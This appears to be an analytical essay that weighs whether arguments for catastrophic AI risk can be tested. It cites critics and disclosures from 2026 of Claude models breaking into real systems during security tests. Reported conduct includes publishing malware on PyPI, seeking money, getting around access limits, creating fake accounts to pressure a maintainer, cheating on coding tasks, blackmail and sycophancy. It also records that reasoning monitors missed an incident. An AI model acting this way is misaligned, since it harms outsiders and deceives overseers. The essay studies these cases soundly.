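Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. They write that the two did not foresee language models or predict that AI with such abilities would be easy to make friendly. When new evidence seemed to challenge their views, Yudkowsky and Soares replied that their theories had always been compatible with it. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to exclude anything. They conclude that, either way, the theory "only ever explains data after the fact".

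MIRI's writers had said years earlier that AI might understand people's values without caring about them, which counts against the charge of reinterpretation, at least on that subject. The rest of the complaint still applies, because a theory can be compatible with an observation without being supported by it.

Barnett and colleagues don't ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence, which they agree would be unreasonable. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems. The book's central claim is about current training methods, so existing models should be able to provide some evidence. They find the nearest thing to it in the book's online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour that they think fit a theory of "alien drives":

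- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
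- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast their theory with the theory that it is easy to make AI nice, and the six listed behaviours are reasonable evidence against that second theory. Barnett and colleagues reply that a third theory, one of "human drives", explains the list better because all six behaviours are "distinctly human". They point out that Hitler was a real person. They also say that the listed behaviours are rare.

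Their reading works best for Grok, which repeated a recognisable human ideology. It is less convincing for the cheating. A model might cheat because it learned from people who cheat, or because training rewarded it for passing tests by any means, and the behaviour would look much the same either way.

The more abstract premise holds up equally well under both theories. Nobody intended Grok to praise Hitler, whether its drives were human or alien. A reader of a forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. Barnett and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour enhancing human intelligence, should also accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans. But the behaviour on the list includes blackmail and flattery,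 and few people would choose to enhance the intelligence of humans who behave that way.

### Friendly chatbots and homemade cookies

The everyday friendliness of chatbots looks like evidence against the premises of arguments for AI risk. Millions of people use chatbots in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained these models until the models said friendly things, so friendly output reveals little about what is inside them.

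Barnett and colleagues object that one could explain away anybody's behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, or might be planning to poison everyone. They say the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

A poisoner would offer the cookies just as cheerfully, so the offer hardly helps us tell the two explanations apart. People dismiss the plot because they know from long experience that poisoners are rare, but nobody has comparable experience of very capable AI. The analogy shows that friendliness is no evidence of hidden hostility, but not how likely hostility was to begin with. Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill this gap by saying that most possible goals behind an AI's friendly role-play would lead to disaster if the AI pursued them hard enough. Garfinkel used his example of aeroplane windows to criticise this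 kind of argument from counting possibilities.

They also argue, by analogy with evolution, that the results of training will be as hard to predict as people's liking for ice cream would have been. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only an organism's genes, which contain nothing it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every part of a neural network. They think human learning is a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

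This weakens the analogy with evolution, but direct training can also go wrong, as it did with the system that kept picking up shields.

### Counting evidence in both directions

Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In her view, Yudkowsky and Soares include facts that support their argument and otherwise retreat to "the realm of pure reason". One of her examples is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Sydney as an AI growing into an alien shape, but do not mention that current techniques handle this problem fairly well. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote, and very few of them met anything like Sydney.

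Collier agrees that these techniques might not work on far more capable systems. But she objects that the authors use current AI to argue that future AI will be dangerous, then treat current AI as uninformative when it behaves well.

Probability theory supports her up to a point. If seeing a hostile chatbot would raise someone's confidence in a premise, not seeing one has to lower it. But the two effects needn't be equal. Suppose a hostile chatbot has a 20 percent chance of appearing if the premise is true and a 2 percent chance if it is false. Its appearance would multiply the odds on the premise by 10, and its absence would multiply them by 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore reasonably give Sydney more weight than many uneventful conversations, but they have to give those conversations some weight too.

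One commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay defended the reliance on reason, arguing that certain failures may not appear until models are very capable. The commenter thought that if a person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, this is enough reason to worry that a smarter AI would do so. When researchers do produce such behaviour in a test, people dismiss the test as artificial, although its purpose was only to show that the behaviour is plausible.

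This is a good defence of taking a risk seriously before anyone has observed it, but it doesn't justify near certainty. That would require an argument strong enough by itself, and the premises about correction and how much power an AI would seek are too uncertain to provide one.

### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Barnett had complained about unfalsifiable theories before, in reply to a MIRI announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, answered that a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival. If two theories predict the same observations, no observation can decide between them, and each is as unfalsifiable as the other. He thinks MIRI's theory and the more hopeful ones predict the same observations until it is nearly too late. He says this is unfortunate for humanity but doesn't make MIRI's theory less plausible.

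Kokotajlo was also frustrated that the opposing position had changed. As he tells it, MIRI claimed that human-level AI was coming and that it would kill everyone, while everyone else denied both claims. As AI improved, the others accepted that it was coming, then dismissed the second claim as unfalsifiable.

He is right that evidence always compares one theory with another, since a likelihood ratio needs two probabilities. The history he gives suggests that MIRI's view passed a real test against people who thought powerful AI was impossible. But this success doesn't favor MIRI's view over the view that powerful AI would come *without* a catastrophe, because both made the same successful prediction.

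Another participant objected that falsifiability isn't symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would falsify the theory "Jesus will not come again", but if he didn't, that would not falsify "Jesus will come again". Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is still slight evidence against the theory that he will come again, and enough such days would nearly refute it.

His answer works only if the first theory includes a claim about when the return will happen. Suppose that, on this theory, the return is certain to happen within 100 years and is equally likely in each year. Fifty years without a return would then halve the odds that the theory is true. Without a deadline, the theory is as hard to refute as "Some AI will escape human control at some time".

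The objector gave an example from a 2007 MIRI blog post, which implied that an AI could earn money and be charismatic. These predictions proved very accurate, but an uncharismatic chatbot in 2025 would not have refuted them, because another AI might still have been charismatic.

Critics also find it odd to be so sure of the final outcome while predicting so little of what happens before it. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually predict where it will appear in the sky beforehand. A defender of MIRI offered radioactive decay as a counterexample. Nobody can predict when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it hasn't decayed after an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

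The counterexample shows that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. But physicists know the half-life because they have measured the decay of many similar atoms, whereas we have no observations of other civilisations building superintelligence. Barnett made a similar reply about chemical reactions. Chemists can predict their end states because they have strong evidence about how reactions settle, but he had yet to see a comparable reason to expect one particular outcome from AI.

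### Models that broke into real systems

The premise "AI may pursue unintended goals" is compatible with almost any evidence, because it would be false only if no AI could ever pursue such goals. By 2026 there were real cases of AI doing something very close to this.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

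Claude Mythos 5 made the most extensive effort. It found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a piece of software that did not exist, and set out to publish malicious software under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get an email address, so it looked for money to pay for a number, but eventually found a free email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

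Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault was in how people had set up the tests. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised this view. Its first assessment had relied on the models' written reasoning, where they kept calling the internet a simulation. Investigators now showed the outputs from the PyPI incident, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 percent of the outputs were signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the system as real for about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even when this could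 cause harm. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight or conceal evidence.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes milder cases. For example, models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

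Its finding about concealment does not cover a separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The four earlier incidents therefore give too favourable a picture of the model's honesty, although deceiving an outsider to complete a task is different from hiding a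 goal from developers.

### Unintended means and unintended goals

Whether these cases involve unintended *goals* depends on what counts as a goal. The testers had given the models their final goal. But nobody intended Mythos 5 to publish real malware, and it pursued that aim through well over a thousand actions. The experts who disagreed about whether an AI's checklist contained goals of its own would probably disagree here too.

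Transformer's article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, about an earlier model, quotes a description of similar behaviour as solving a user's task "by unwanted means" rather than pursuing a hidden goal. The article argues that this is still the failure researchers have feared for decades. Its example is a much more powerful model that, when told to solve the climate crisis, might consider getting rid of the people who cause it.

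The search for money is also a small, real example of instrumental convergence. But Mythos 5 was looking for only enough money to buy a phone number, and it found another way when it couldn't get the money, so Thorstad's objection to the stronger claim about power still applies.

### How far the incidents support the conclusion

One clear case is enough to show that AI *can* act on aims nobody intended. How strongly such incidents support a prediction of human extinction depends on how likely they would have been if the prediction were false.

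Suppose a reader gives extinction a 10 percent chance, and thinks such incidents 95 percent likely in a world heading for it.

| Chance of such incidents if AI will not cause extinction | Likelihood ratio | Chance of extinction after the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 11.7% |
| 40% | 2.38 | 20.9% |

Barnett and colleagues belong nearer the top row. Eight months before the first disclosure, they wrote that the most plausible risks from AI were those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Someone who thought developers already had such behaviour under control should change their mind more than Barnett and colleagues should.

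The details of the incidents provide evidence on both sides. Reassuringly, when investigators reran parts of the PyPI incident and stated unambiguously that the internet was real, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route. Another model stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, but Anthropic suspects this was luck, because the model usually carried on in reruns.

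Other findings are more worrying. A reminder to stay within the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns if it came right before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. Monitoring software that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the events as unreal. It is also less reassuring that investigators found no hidden goals, since they look for them partly by reading the same kind of reasoning.

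Even a perfect search of current AI systems that found no hidden goals would be only modest evidence against catastrophe. Many people who expect a catastrophe think such goals will become visible, or dangerous, only in much more capable systems.

### Premises that could still fail

Many possible premises lie between "AI may pursue unintended goals" and "AI will kill everyone". Anthropic's alignment researchers look for "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", such as an AI that alters records or hides a change to a program, because developers can measure these failures. In some of their case studies, a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model, which goes further than the break-ins did.

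The premises in this table are more informative than the weak premise, and each could turn out to be false. They concern the leading models released up to the end of 2028.

| Premise | Evidence from the 2026 incidents | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Without added safeguards, models will often harm outsiders to complete a task | In a replica of one test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent | The rate falls close to zero in tests that models can't distinguish from real work |
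| Models will gather much more money or access than their tasks require | Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number | Models keep stopping at what the task requires |
| Models will pursue the same unintended goal across unrelated tasks | None found in the four break-ins | Independent investigators with full access keep finding none in much more capable models |
| Models will hide such goals from their developers | No concealment of evidence in the four break-ins, but fake identities in the AISI case | Auditors reliably find goals that other researchers have planted in models, and find no others |

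All four could be false and the weak premise could still be true. How much the failure of one should reduce someone's fear of catastrophe depends on their version of the argument. The failure of the third premise would seriously weaken a version that requires AI systems with persistent goals, while the first premise matters more if the argument requires only powerful systems that complete their tasks recklessly. Writers who say beforehand which of these premises they need will find it harder to explain away a failure.

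The first premise is hard to test because models may recognise when they are being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good test results, so more of them wouldn't show which explanation is right. Researchers could instead compare test results with records of ordinary use, or suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether it behaves worse.
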